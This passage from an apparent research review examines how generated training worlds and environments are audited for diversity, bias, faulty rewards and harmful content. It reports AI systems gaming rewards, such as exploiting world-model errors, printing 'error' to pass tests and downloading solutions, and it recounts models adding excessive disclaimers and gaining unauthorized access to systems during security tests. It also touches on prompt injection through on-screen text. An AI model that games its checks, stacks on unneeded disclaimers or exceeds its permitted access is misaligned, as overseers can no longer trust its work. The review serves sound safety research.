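The score also depends on the formula. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) introduces variants that weight rare items more heavily and others that are most sensitive to duplicates, and recommends using one of each. *Do Vendi Scores Converge with Finite Samples?* (2024) notes that the score takes so much computation that samples are usually kept below 10,000. With some similarity functions, that is too few for the score to converge, so two teams using different sample sizes could get different scores for the same generator.

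Most teams will compute distances or Vendi scores from embeddings, the numerical summaries that a training record can store in place of video, rather than list the features by hand. The result depends on which differences the embedding network captures. A lamp that covers a thousandth of the picture may hardly change the numbers.

### Comparing worlds with a reference set

Unlike these scores, precision and recall involve a standard for what the worlds ought to contain, because they compare generated pictures with a reference set, usually of real ones. *Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall* (2018) introduced them for generators because a single score can't distinguish poor pictures from a lack of variety. Precision is the share of generated pictures that fall within the range of the real ones, and recall is the share of real pictures that fall within the range of the generated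 ones.

*Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models* (Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues, 2019) proposed a widely used way to compute precision and recall. The method embeds 50,000 real and 50,000 generated pictures as points, then draws a sphere around each point, just large enough to reach its third-nearest neighbor in the same set. A picture is within a set's range if it falls inside any of that set's spheres. The team tested a face generator at a setting that favors quality over variety. Its pictures looked good but had similar colors, poses and backgrounds, and the metric correctly gave it high precision and low recall. Developers who tune a world generator for attractive footage could likewise reduce its variety without noticing.

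For training worlds, recall is more useful than precision. If it is measured against photographs of 5,000 real warehouses, low recall would show that the generator misses many kinds of warehouse. But if the bays in those photographs all have lamps, as the generated ones do, the lack of unlit bays won't affect the score. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues also prefer an embedding that works better for their purpose, presumably because it is less sensitive to exactly where things are in the picture, but for the robot, a lamp over the bay is very different from a lamp over the office door.

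All of these measures are in doubt. Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, tested six pairs of such metrics on artificial data with known right answers. Every metric failed many of the tests, and the researchers conclude that practitioners can't rely on any current metric for an absolute judgment. One test compares two sets that differ in a single dimension and agree in many others, which is the simplest form of the lamp problem. *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage* (2025) offers two new metrics designed to meet this criticism. Even a metric that passed every test would show only that the two sets differ somewhere.

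Comparing each feature with the reward is therefore the most useful way to find a potential proxy goal, and it needs no special software. However, it misses features that never vary. If every bay has a lamp, nobody can compute a success rate without lamps. The team therefore needs a separate list of everything present in all, or nearly all, of the sampled worlds. The comparison also produces false alarms. At the usual 5% level, about five of 100 features will seem to go with reward by chance alone, as will nearly 250 of the 4,950 possible pairs. Some real links are also harmless, such as a higher success rate when the bay is close. Somebody has to review the strongest links and decide which ones could mislead the agent.

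### The 1,000 environments of Agent World Model

Agent World Model is one of the few generators of training worlds with a published diversity analysis. Its environments imitate apps and websites, such as a shop or a booking service, and each has a database and tools the agent uses to operate it. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, started from the names of 100 popular websites and had GPT-5 invent more services until they had 1,000. They rejected a new service if its description had a similarity above 0.85 to an existing one, where 1 means identical, and they capped common categories such as online shopping. GPT-5 then wrote ten tasks, a database, the tools and the checking code for each service.

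| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Average distance between embeddings | 0.31 to 0.35 in samples of 100, depending on which language model wrote the environments |
| Number of topics covered | Still rising as the set approached 1,000 |
| Functions with nearly the same structure in two environments | None |
| Overlap in the names of tool addresses | 0.4% on average |
| Overlap in the words of the code | 18% on average, 32% at most |

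These results rule out the worst outcome, in which a generator writes the same shop a thousand times under different names. The average distance between environments also stayed level as the set grew, so later environments weren't simply close variants of earlier ones. Variety helped in training. A small agent trained on 10 environments did much worse on outside benchmarks than one trained on 100, and training on 526 brought further gains.

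The average distance of 0.34 for GPT-5's environments is hard to interpret because there is no corresponding figure for 1,000 real apps. Wang and colleagues computed the embeddings from the descriptions, database layouts and tools. They did not include the tasks and the code that checks them, which determine what earns reward.

The names provide information that the scores don't capture. The paper prints a random sample of 100, and three of them are pet-sitting services: PawSitter, SitBuddy and WalkLoop. Two others sell virtual goods. Based on three in 100, the whole set would contain between 10 and 85 pet-sitting services, at 95% confidence. They may share no code, but the agent could well face the same kind of booking in all of them. The sample also includes AT&T, Charles Schwab and software for homeowners' associations, which suggests that the set leans towards American business.

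Wang and colleagues designed every environment so that tasks begin after the user has logged in, and the databases contain nothing related to logins. They also included no tasks that the agent ought to refuse. An agent trained there never practices checking whether someone has permission, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that an overeager one could access data without authorization. None of the measures in the table would reveal this risk. The effect of leaving out tasks to refuse is less clear. After training, the score of the middle-sized of three agents fell from 76% to 71% on a benchmark's hallucination section, while the other two hardly changed. Wang and colleagues think the drop was probably due to a reward rule that always encouraged tool use.

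The agents also trained on only 526 of the 1,000 environments, to save computing power, so the diversity figures apply to training only if those 526 were representative. Each agent also never solved about a quarter of its tasks. The learning algorithm compares several attempts at the same task, so a task that the agent always fails teaches it little about what success looks like. The worlds that did teach it this were therefore a narrower set than the ones it trained in, and a thorough audit would measure that set separately.

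### Who and what appears in generated video

No one seems to have published a similar analysis of an interactive world model. *Oneira* (2026) presents such a model but notes only that the model may inherit biases from its training data and the existing models it builds on. The nearest evidence comes from text-to-video generators, which learn from similar footage but produce a finished clip with no agent in it.

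Of the two models without preference tuning that Cai and colleagues audited, ModelScope, an open model from 2023, was the more skewed, and its tuned version was slightly more skewed still. They write that ModelScope showed White people in about 91% of the videos of "a person", but their results fit a share of 97%, or 407 of 420 videos. The 91% figure is right if they measured the deviation from an even split among seven ethnic groups, but the published deviations add up only if the baseline was an even split among the five groups that appeared at all.

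This slip affects one of their conclusions. T2V-Turbo is a version of VideoCrafter-2 tuned to produce videos that people prefer. The tuning hardly changed the share of White people, which went from 89.0% to 88.8%, but the score for White overrepresentation fell from 0.69 to 0.64. The score fell mostly because the tuned model showed no recognizably Black people in response to neutral prompts, which left only four groups and raised the baseline from a fifth to a quarter. Reporting plain counts next to any score would prevent this kind of error. The tuning also raised the share of men from about 88% to 92% where prompts named an ethnicity but no gender.

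These models are old, and newer ones may be better, but the evidence on the newer ones is mostly less systematic. *VABench* (2025) reports that Google's Veo 3 mostly generates people with Caucasian features, while Seedance, a model from an Asian developer, mostly generates people who look Asian. This comes from looking through samples, not from a count, and the suggested cause, the origin of the training footage, is a hypothesis. If it is right, mixing two such generators would balance the overall numbers. But people's appearance would then correlate with everything else that differs between the generators, such as building style, and an agent could learn to rely on that correlation.

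*Gender Bias in Text-to-Video Generation Models* (2025) found that OpenAI's Sora often linked men and women with stereotypical jobs and behavior. *VEAT Quantifies Implicit Associations in Text-to-Video Generator Sora* (2026) measured associations between groups of people and occupations or awards, and found the same biases in bare scenes and in 30 videos with more detailed scenes. These associations matter more for an agent than the overall shares of men and women do. If nearly every supervisor in the training worlds is a man, a robot rewarded for following the supervisor's instructions might learn to follow men. This is an inference, since neither study involved agents.

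By contrast, Liu and Zhang (2026) conclude in *Are Video Generation Models Geographically Fair?* that Sora 2's visual knowledge is fairly even across regions. They used the model to generate videos of 500 tourist attractions around the world and had people rate how well each video matched a photograph, on a scale from 0 to 5. The average ratings were 3.0 for Africa, 2.9 for Asia, 3.0 for Europe and 3.6 for the Americas. The conclusion depends partly on their decision to treat any difference of less than one point as negligible. The gap between the Americas and Asia was 0.69, with a confidence interval from 0.38 to 0.99, which excludes zero and falls just below that one-point threshold. The African average is based on eight attractions.

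Even so, the study is good evidence against the simple view that generators can depict only Western places. Its results are also more compatible with the other audits than they seem, because the studies tested different things. Liu and Zhang named each attraction and described it in detail, so they tested what the model can produce on request. Cai and colleagues tested what models produce when the prompt leaves the matter open. A generator can draw a temple in Kyoto accurately when asked and still never place a warehouse in Japan unless the prompt calls for it.

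Specifying a culture in the prompt may not be enough either. *CultureScore* (2026) evaluated three video models with 2,943 prompts about ten countries. Evaluators, mostly from the countries concerned, ranked the model with the best visual quality last in cultural faithfulness, so a team that chooses a generator for its image quality could get the least culturally accurate one. More detailed prompts improved the setting most, while people's behavior remained the most persistent failure. An agent in such a world might see the right street signs but learn to move through a crowd from people who behave as they would somewhere else. *CultureVidBench* (2026) found that generators have particular trouble with culturally appropriate writing and sound, and Genie 4 now produces sound.

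Mitrokhov (2024), in *Between world models and model worlds*, makes a more general objection from media studies: researchers present models trained on internet-scale data as general simulators of the world, although the data are partial and finite and come from particular cultures at a particular time. Mitrokhov bases this argument on a close reading of technical papers and does not measure any model's output. The audits support the objection for a generator's defaults, but Liu and Zhang's results weaken it for places named in the prompt. A developer can check both cases for a given world model by running the same agent in worlds generated from the prompts "a warehouse" and "a warehouse in Lagos", then comparing the counts from each set with counts from photographs of real warehouses in Lagos.

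## Checking the tasks, rules and rewards of generated worlds

A varied and fully recorded set of worlds can still teach an agent the wrong thing if one of its rules, tasks or rewards is faulty. *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) describes an early and well-known case, in which an agent trained inside a neural network's copy of the video game Doom.

### A dreamed copy of Doom

In this version of the game, the player has to dodge fireballs that monsters shoot across a room. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute). Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games played with random moves. One network learned to compress each picture into 64 numbers, and another learned to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the player would die. A small controller then learned to play entirely within these predictions, which the paper calls a dream.

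In the first experiments, the controller learned to move in ways that kept the monsters from firing, or that made fireballs vanish as they formed. Neither method works in the real game. The prediction network was trained only on random play, so a practiced controller could reach situations where the predictions were wrong, and training rewarded it for exploiting the errors that kept it alive. The controller also received the network's internal state as an input, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to giving a player access to the game engine's memory.

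They added randomness as a remedy. The network gives probabilities for several possible next moments, such as a monster firing or holding still, and a setting called the temperature controls how random the choice among them is. They trained agents at five temperatures and tested each in 100 real games, where an average score of 750 counts as solving the task.

| Temperature | Average score in the dream | Average score in the real game |
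|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |
| Random moves | – | 210 |

At a temperature of 0.10, the monsters in the dream never fired, because the network almost always produced the most likely outcome. The agent had nothing to dodge, and in the real game it did about as well as an agent moving at random. At higher temperatures, a trick that depends on one particular error becomes unreliable, because the same moves no longer lead to the same result. Too much randomness makes the dream too hard to learn from, which probably explains the lower score at 1.30.

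Anyone who saw only the dream scores would have picked one of the two worst agents. Ha and Schmidhuber could identify the best temperature because they had the real game to test in. A developer who trains an agent in an invented city has no real version of that city to test the agent in.

### Robots that walk only in imagination

World models have improved greatly since 2018, but agents still exploit their errors. In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) rebuilt a published world model of a four-legged robot and trained walking controllers in three rebuilt versions and in the original developers' release. Inside their world models, the controllers from the rebuilt versions earned rewards between 3.79 and 5.13, while the one from the original release earned 2.07. When Singh ran all four in a conventional physics simulator, the three with higher rewards fell in every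 episode, and the other fell in 10%.

The rebuilt models had learned from 10,000 recorded moments of trotting that included no falls, so they rarely predicted one. At most 0.2% of the episodes they predicted ended in a fall, although the same controllers always fell in the physics simulator.

*GroundedDream* (2026) reports a similar bias for robots that handle objects. It tested several saved versions of one agent in world models and in a conventional simulator, from matching starting points. Two of the world models overestimated how often the agent succeeded, especially for its weaker versions, so the gap between weak and strong versions looked smaller than it was. *GroundedDream* suggests that world models trained mainly on successful demonstrations continue to overpredict success when an agent departs from those demonstrations. If the reward model then scores the imagined video, it will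 reward a grasp that would have failed.

Making the world model predict more accurately may not produce better controllers. Singh fine-tuned the released model on data from the test physics, producing 18 altered copies. All of them predicted the robot's motion better than the original, both one step and eight steps ahead, but in 13 of them most of the controllers trained there failed to walk. Running a controller already known to walk inside each model was a better check. Its performance in a model correlated with the quality of the controllers trained there, with a rank correlation of about 0.8. This was a secondary result for one robot on flat ground, with no hardware test. All the models compared descended from the same original, so the check may partly measure how far each copy had moved from it.

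Remedies can create new loopholes. One common safeguard runs several predictors at once and lowers the reward when they disagree, to keep the agent out of situations where the model's predictions are unreliable. In one of Singh's simulators, this penalty outweighed any reward the agent could earn by walking, so the agent learned to end the imagined episode immediately. Episodes shrank from 228 steps to one.

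World models can still be useful for training. In *WoVR* (2026), Jiang, Zhou and colleagues started some imagined episodes close to the point where the agent usually failed, which left less time for errors to build up. They also retrained the world model partway through on new episodes from the improved agent. On a set of simulated robot tasks, success rose from 40.5% to 69.5%. An earlier method with the same amount of non-imagined data, but without these precautions, reached 50.9% and made no progress on the longest tasks. *PlayWorld* (2026) found that some agents partly collapsed into exploiting false predictions, but concluded that real gains are possible as long as such predictions don't dominate the learning. These methods depend on fresh data from the environment that the world model imitates, and an invented city has no such environment to collect data from.

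### How Agent World Model builds an environment

A world written as code keeps a record of facts such as whether a door is locked, but the code may contain mistakes. Agent World Model is a useful case because Wang and colleagues published both the pipeline and an audit of what it produced.

GPT-5 expands the 100 website names into 1,000 services, writes ten tasks for each service, and builds the rest of the environment from those tasks. It designs a database with only the tables that the tasks need, then fills it with sample records so that every task is possible from the start. A task to change a product's stock level, for example, needs at least one product in stock. Next, it specifies the tools the agent can use, then writes the code behind them. Finally, for each task, it writes a function that compares the database before and after the agent's attempt. The average environment has about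 18 tables, 35 tools and 2,000 lines of code. Generating 100 environments cost about $57.

The pipeline runs the database, the sample data and the code after writing each one. If one fails, GPT-5 receives a summary of the error and tries again, up to five times. The pipeline tolerates failures in up to 10% of the tables or sample records, but the finished environment has to start. This catches code that crashes, but a refund tool that runs without an error and credits the wrong customer would pass. The same language model also writes the task, the tools and the check, so one misunderstanding can affect all three without causing an error.

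### What the audit found

Wang and colleagues had two language models look for bugs in 100 of the environments. The same two models also reviewed EnvScaler, another collection of machine-written environments, for comparison.

| | Agent World Model, judged by GPT-5.1 | Agent World Model, judged by Claude Sonnet 4.5 | EnvScaler, judged by GPT-5.1 | EnvScaler, judged by Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
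| Environments with a bug | 74% | 83% | 88% | 83% |
| Bugs per environment | 4.13 | 2.70 | 1.82 | 2.21 |
| Tasks blocked by a bug | 14.0% | 11.5% | 57.1% | 46.8% |

The number of bugs is a poor guide to how usable an environment is. EnvScaler has fewer bugs per environment than Agent World Model, but they block about four times as large a share of its tasks. Many bugs in Agent World Model affect only unusual inputs. Wang and colleagues inspected bugs manually and attributed 44% of them to missing checks on such inputs and another 14% to operations that conflict with the database's own rules. About 4% of training episodes hit a runtime error.

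The share of blocked tasks is the most worrying figure. If the 100 environments are representative, about 380 to 460 of the 3,315 training tasks were blocked. Wang and colleagues take the quarter of tasks that the agents never solved as evidence that the tasks are challenging, but blocked tasks could account for about half of those failures.

A blocked task mostly wastes computing power, but it can also do harm. The learning algorithm makes 16 attempts at each task and compares their rewards. The size and direction of the push that attempt *k* receives is

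$$A_k=\frac{R_k-\bar R}{\sigma_R}$$

where *R_k* is its reward, *R̄* the average over the 16 attempts and *σ_R* their standard deviation. If all 16 fail and earn 0, the agent learns nothing. Suppose instead that the judge wrongly marks one attempt as complete and gives it a 1. The average is then 1/16 and the standard deviation about 0.24, so this attempt gets a push of 3.9. A success on a task that half the attempts solve gets a push of 1. The algorithm emphasizes rare successes because they are usually the most informative, but on a blocked task every success is a false one.

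The judge's accuracy therefore matters especially for broken tasks. In Agent World Model, a language model makes the final decision after seeing both the agent's actions and the result of the database comparison. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that created a duplicate event by mistake and then added a session to the wrong one. Every tool call had succeeded, so the actions alone looked fine, but the comparison showed that the intended event hadn't changed. In another case, the item the agent had to create already existed. Code that expected a change would have failed the agent, but the language model correctly passed it. Agents trained with this combined judge did at least as well as those trained with the language model or the database comparison alone. To test the judge's consistency, Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.1 judge 100 attempts five times each, and its verdict varied on 9%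 of them. The test did not measure whether the verdicts were correct.

### A reward that discouraged declining

Agent World Model also has a small example of a sensible reward with an unwanted effect. Agents often call tools incorrectly at first, so Wang and colleagues ended an episode with a reward of −1 as soon as the agent broke a formatting rule. The penalty worked. Without it, more than 20% of episodes still had format errors after 50 training steps, and the agent completed fewer than 40% of its tasks.

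One of the rules requires an agent that takes more than one turn to make at least one successful tool call after listing the available tools. If none of the tools can do what a user asks, an agent that lists them and then says so breaks the rule and gets −1, while an agent that uses the wrong tool and fails gets 0. No training task called for declining, so the rule never took away a reward the agent deserved, but the agent never earned a reward by declining either.

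Wang and colleagues suspect that this rule lowered the middle-sized agent's score on hallucination tests. The evidence is thin because the other two agents' scores hardly changed, although the largest agent had trained for only a third as many steps. The published comparison with and without the rule covers format errors and task completion but not these tests. EnvScaler's agents scored higher on the same tests after training. Its middle-sized agent rose from 76% to 90%, but its score on some ordinary tool calls fell from 60% to 34%, as one would expect from an agent that declines too often. Whatever the exact cause, the choice of training environments seems to have changed how readily the agents declined, and counting bugs would not have revealed this.

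### Rewards that pay for the wrong solution

In reward hacking, an agent collects the main reward without doing the task. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a cleaning robot that has to minimize visible clutter and does so by hiding things in the wrong cabinets. The paper collects 26 cases of surprising behavior from across AI research, many of which exploited loopholes that experienced researchers had left open.

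Large training runs in software environments turn up many such loopholes. *Avalon-M1* reports that its 147 environments were audited before training but still needed 305 more fixes during it, in 114 code repositories. Sixty environments had disclosed some form of the correct answer to the agent, most often in error messages or feedback. In another environment, the agent had to write a program that runs files in a format called WebAssembly, and most of the tests expected an error. A program that printed "error" every time received 75% of the best honest score, and the agent ended 53 of 225 sessions with such a program.

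Agents also switched to another loophole when one was closed. In one set of coding tasks, the developers removed the solution from the project's stored history. In the next audit, agents had downloaded it from the internet instead in 24 of 66 sessions. Those sessions averaged a reward of 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the others.

In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) estimated how often such rewards end up in training data. One public coding agent had learned from 5,016 recorded solutions, each kept because it passed its task's tests. Rajan ran 873 of them alongside the correct solution, and 19.4% behaved differently from it in a case that the task description mentioned. Many of these differences were harmless, and a language model judged 6.9% of the solutions to be wrong. One of these contained a special case for the exact input used in the test.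 Two further reviews by language models gave a range of 6.4% to 10.5%, but no person labeled any of the cases.

### What Anthropic reported in August 2026

The most detailed account of flawed environments at a leading developer is Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The company published it on August 31, after Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during security tests. The training environments it describes are software that AI systems didn't necessarily write.

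Anthropic had been building tools to monitor its training since Claude Sonnet 3.7, when it noticed the model's tendency to hack rewards only late in the process. The tools grew from a handful of classifiers into an automated review of every environment before and during training, but a person still had to decide what to do about each flagged environment. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could vet them, and problems were accumulating faster than staff could filter or fix them.

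In February, while training Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic staff noticed that the model was addressing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies, even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. Prompts in some other environments did mention one. As with following lamps, the model had carried a feature of some training worlds into others where it had no role. The model also kept earning a reward meant for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Anthropic went back to a version of the model saved before these habits appeared, discarding three days of training, and changed the environments so that the model wouldn't learn them again. A developer can go back like this only if it has saved versions and some idea of when the behavior began.

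In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to its training environments for about a month. It had also found that a fraction of its runs had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. The company tries to avoid this because it could teach a model to hide its real reasoning. During the freeze, engineers rebuilt the system so that all environments and rewards had to follow one specification, and the environments' owners tested and repaired them. Anthropic flagged over 10% of the environments it was using for reward hacking, broken tasks or wrong configuration. Each flagged environment needed repair and a new certification before it could be used in another training run.

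The new process still missed some problems. Human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Other problems never triggered a warning. Anthropic says it is tightening its criteria for dismissing warnings, and over the summer it paused higher-risk environments for several weeks while it built a classifier to monitor them.

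Anthropic's 10% and the 74% in Agent World Model measure different things, so they don't show that machine-written environments are seven times worse. Anthropic counted environments with problems serious enough to remove them from training, in a collection it had already been filtering. The 74% includes every environment with at least one bug, even if the bug is in a tool that the agent may never use. The share of blocked tasks is closer to what Anthropic was looking for, but it is a share of tasks, not environments, and doesn't cover rewards that an agent could exploit.

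### Training on 80 environments with known flaws

Anthropic deliberately trained a model comparable to its Opus models on 80 flawed environments to see how they would affect it. The environments came from Anthropic's real training collection. In each, either a model had already hacked the reward during a real training run, or a review had found that one could.

The resulting model strongly pursued high scores, and in simulated tests it would take potentially harmful actions to complete a task. It behaved worse in the simulated security tests than it had before this training, and worse than several of Anthropic's public models. Anthropic concludes that substantial reward hacking in training can cause a model to behave harmfully in other situations.

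This is good evidence that the flaws can have effects far beyond the tasks that contain them. It is weaker evidence about a normal training run, where perhaps a tenth of the environments are flawed and the rest reward honest work. The most informative comparison would be with the same model trained on repaired versions of the 80 environments, since reinforcement learning might change a model's behavior even without loopholes. The public models partly serve as this comparison because they trained mostly on vetted environments.

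The experiment also doesn't establish what caused the security incidents. Anthropic suspects that imperfect environments contributed. One of the problems was a tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way justified continuing the task. In a later assessment, Anthropic searched its training data for the origin of this tendency and found no single cause. The tendency appeared in training episodes but didn't become more frequent as training went on, which suggests that the environments weren't directly rewarding it.

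### Searching for loopholes and repairing them

Some developers now use an agent to search environments for loopholes before training begins. For *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a "hack agent" probed the coding environments and the team closed the loopholes it found, repeating the process until the agent could find no more in any environment.

If a model tries to exploit an environment and fails, that result applies only to that model. In 49 tasks from a popular coding benchmark, Rajan found that Claude Sonnet 4 could pass the tests with a solution that behaved differently from the correct one in 22% of tasks, while the newer Sonnet 5.5 could do so in 58%. An environment that was safe for last year's agent may therefore be unsafe for a newer one. It can also become unsafe within weeks if training makes the agent more capable.

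Closing one loophole can also leave others open. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) found loopholes in 22% of 1,860 tasks, often several different ones in the same task, and recommends a new search after every repair. For the benchmark *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), engineers repaired or removed 480 of 731 coding tasks, which Rajan estimates took 404 hours of work. Rajan then attacked 100 of the tasks in the new release and still found loopholes in 23.

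Language models can write repairs, but the repairs have to be run to check that they work. In Rajan's experiments, 62% of the tests that a model wrote to block a loophole also rejected the correct solution. A second model judged that 7 of 8 vulnerable tasks had been repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one repair.

Checking tasks for *SWE-Bench Pro V2* took about 33 minutes each. At that rate, checking the 10,000 tasks in Agent World Model would take one engineer around 5,500 hours, or nearly three years of work. Generating them cost less than $600. A developer who can't afford the review can generate fewer worlds and train agents only in reviewed ones.

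### A checklist

These checks apply to individual worlds or small groups. They work best in this order because an impossible task makes the results of later checks hard to interpret.

- Can the agent complete the task? For a world written as code, keep a solution that earns full reward and run it again after every change to the world. For a world model, have a person or a reliable agent complete the task from the same starting point. Treat any task that no agent has ever solved as broken until someone has looked at it. If a bug ends an episode, leave the episode out of training; don't record it as a failure.
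- Can the agent earn the reward without doing the task? Submit an empty answer, a constant one and a random one, all of which should earn about zero. If the task is to tell valid cases from invalid ones, reward the share of valid cases recognized plus the share of invalid cases recognized, minus 1. An agent that always gives the same answer then gets nothing. Next, take a correct result and damage it. Rajan did this for 40 scientific tasks, and five graders accepted clearly wrong results, including one where the requested values were missing altogether. Finally, let an agent at least as capable as the one in training look for loopholes, and inspect the highest-scoring episodes by hand.
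- Do the instruction, the world and the reward agree? Have one reviewer write down what the instruction requires and another what the reward checks, then compare the two lists. In a world model, confirm that the object in the instruction appears in the scene and is still there when the agent arrives. Look for rules that punish a correct response, such as declining an impossible request, and include some tasks where declining earns the reward.
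- Do the rules match the place where the agent will work? If a real or conventionally simulated version exists, run the same agents in both and compare their success rates. Include a weak agent, since world models tend to flatter weak ones. If there is no such version, test things that hold everywhere. Walk away from a locked door and return, push a box against a wall, or stand still and see whether the scene drifts toward the goal. For a copy of a real service, check what it refuses to do as well, such as booking the same room twice.

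Whoever runs these checks should also record every dismissed warning and the reviewer's reason for dismissing it. A second person can then recheck a random sample of these warnings, which could reveal whether reviewers are dismissing real problems.

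## Harmful, deceptive and infringing content in generated worlds

A world with a solvable task and a correct reward can still contain a copied character, a false sign or a dangerous stunt that goes unpunished. Most public evidence about what appears in interactive worlds comes from journalists who tried Google's Project Genie in January 2026.

### What Project Genie produced

In *Project Genie*, Rivas, Breece and Chambers (2026) announced on January 29 that paying subscribers in the United States could use Genie 3 through Project Genie. The user describes a place and a character, an image model draws them, and Genie turns the picture into a world to explore, according to TechCrunch's *I built marshmallow castles in Google's new AI world generator*.

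Jay Peters of The Verge had early access to Google's Project Genie. Nintendo Life's *Google's 'Project Genie' Is Basically A Massive Plagiarism Tool* (2026) quotes his description of a generated world that closely resembled Nintendo's The Legend of Zelda: Breath of the Wild, including its hero, Link, with a working paraglider. Kotaku reports that Peters also made a playable imitation of Super Mario 64 and a mixture of two Metroid Prime games.

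Project Genie refused a prompt that named characters from Kingdom Hearts, a game series with Disney characters. When Peters described the characters without naming them, it generated a preview image with obvious lookalikes of Donald and Goofy, then refused to turn the image into a world. Project Genie therefore had more than one check, and the later one may have examined the image.

Peters asked Google why Nintendo's characters got through. According to Nintendo Wire, Diego Rivas, a product manager at Google DeepMind, replied that the company was monitoring closely and listening to feedback. Google also said it had trained the model mainly on publicly available web data. Shortly before The Verge published its article, Project Genie stopped making Super Mario 64 worlds; the reason given was the "interests of third-party content providers".

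TechCrunch's reporter could not get Project Genie to generate nudity or anything resembling Disney's work. It even refused mermaids and ice queens, which are much older than Disney's versions. Disney had sent Google a cease-and-desist letter the month before. The results suggest that the filter depended more on who had complained than on any general rule about copying. Creative Bloq's *Can Google's Project Genie really 'make Mario and Zelda games'* compares this with OpenAI's video generator Sora 2, which allowed copyrighted characters until OpenAI received legal threats. ScreenHub's *Google's Project Genie AI game creation tool is already sparking copyright takedowns* reports that users posted clips with Link, Mario and Shadow the Hedgehog, and that copyright holders had some of them removed. Its claim that Project Genie had no guardrails against copying is too strong, given the refusals.

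The paraglider surprised Peters, who guessed that the model had learned from many videos of players jumping and then gliding. If that is right, the footage led the model to generate a world where jumping off high places is safe, though nobody wrote that rule. A person exploring the world finds this charming, but an agent training in it could learn that such jumps are safe.

These tests are good evidence that a user could get imitations of famous games. They provide little evidence about violence or real people's likenesses, and none about how often unwanted content appears when nobody asks for it.

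Journalists don't seem to have published a comparable test of Genie 4. Google DeepMind writes that it evaluated the model internally, gave it to trusted testers first and applies "strict safety guardrails" in line with its policies for other models, but its product page gives no results. Speech makes filtering harder, since a filter that checks only images can't catch what a character says.

Oasis, a 2024 model from Decart and Etched, deliberately imitated a protected game. *Genie 2* (Willison, 2024) describes it as a Minecraft clone that generated each frame from the previous one.

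### Harm to people

Generated worlds may contain violent or sexual scenes, or a real person's face or voice used without that person's consent. According to Google's *Get started with Project Genie*, only adults can use the service, and they can flag offensive output. The document also mentions precautions for minors and for uploaded photos of people.

Nobody may be watching a generated world during training, in which case the people at risk are those who review the recordings afterwards, possibly hundreds in a day. A leaked recording can also invade someone's privacy, even if nobody saw the world while the agent was in it. If a generator produced illegal images of children, the developer could unknowingly store them and would face the same legal limits on viewing such images as the auditors of LAION-5B.

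### Harm to what an agent learns

The content of a generated world affects an agent through the rewards the agent earns there. The best evidence concerns harmful behavior that training rewards. The model that Anthropic deliberately trained on 80 flawed environments became more willing to take harmful actions in simulated tests. Those environments were software, and the rewarded behavior was cheating, not violence. The idea that a robot would learn to hurt people from generated video is an inference, but the incentive is easy to see. In the mouse experiments, each step of delay multiplied the reward by 0.999. Under that rule, a robot that saves 100 steps by pushing through a group of people earns about 10% more reward than one that walks around them, unless something in the world or the reward penalizes pushing.

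A separate problem is that a generated world's rules can be wrong, so that harm has no consequences. Singh demonstrated this for damage to the agent itself, with walking robots whose world models hardly ever predicted a fall. For damage to others, the case rests on argument rather than demonstration. Web footage leaves out many consequences, since game characters survive long drops and films cut away after a crash. A sample prompt on the Genie 4 page describes a couple on a motorcycle, with the driver wearing no helmet and looking around anxiously. The scene is harmless in a film but would be a poor example for an agent learning to ride.

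False or unreadable signs could teach an agent to ignore signs altogether. Suppose a robot must choose between two doors, and a sign names the right one. Walking over to read it takes 60 steps, or two and a half seconds at 24 steps a second. If a share *q* of signs is readable and correct, and the robot guesses when it can't read one, reading pays only when

$$0.999^{60}\cdot\frac{1+q}{2}>\frac{1}{2}\quad\Rightarrow\quad q>0.062$$

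Genie 4 often renders legible text only when the prompt supplies it. If fewer than about 6% of signs are readable, the robot earns more reward in training by never looking at them, and it may then ignore a wet-floor sign in a real building. The calculation shows that this incentive exists but doesn't show whether agents respond to it.

If characters in training are nearly always right, their speech could cause the opposite problem, with agents learning to trust what they are told even when it is wrong. Shah and colleagues' agent learned to follow a helpful partner, then kept following a partner that led it into penalties. That partner moved but didn't speak, so applying the result to speech is again an inference.

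On-screen text is a more familiar danger, since security researchers have repeatedly made finished agents obey instructions planted in web pages, a technique called prompt injection. An agent like SIMA 2 also reads its surroundings through a language model, so text on a wall can interfere with its user's instructions. Training could make it more likely to obey such text. Another Genie 4 prompt is for a ski run with arrows, route markers and coin-like targets, and an agent rewarded for following these might later follow arrows that a stranger put up. The closest evidence is the Anthropic model that addressed "the reviewer" even in tasks that mentioned none, but this doesn't show that an agent comes to treat any visible text as a command.

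### Whether a world copies a protected work

Copyright protects the particular form of a work, such as its artwork, music and the appearance of its characters, but not an idea or a rule of play. Anyone can make a game whose hero glides off cliffs, but the game may infringe copyright if that hero looks like Link from The Legend of Zelda. Under US law, the copyright owner has to show that the maker had access to the work and copied enough protected material to make the two substantially similar. Access is easier to argue when a generator was trained on publicly available web data, which includes a lot of game footage.

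A generated world can contain copied content even when its prompt doesn't mention the source, as the Kingdom Hearts lookalikes showed. If a developer searches a million prompts for "Mario" and finds nothing, Mario could still appear in the worlds.

Worlds written as code raise fewer of these problems, because much of what they imitate is how things work. Agent World Model's booking sites can offer the same services as real booking sites without copying their code or pictures. Using real company names mainly raises questions of trademark law.

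### Whether training an agent there is a further use

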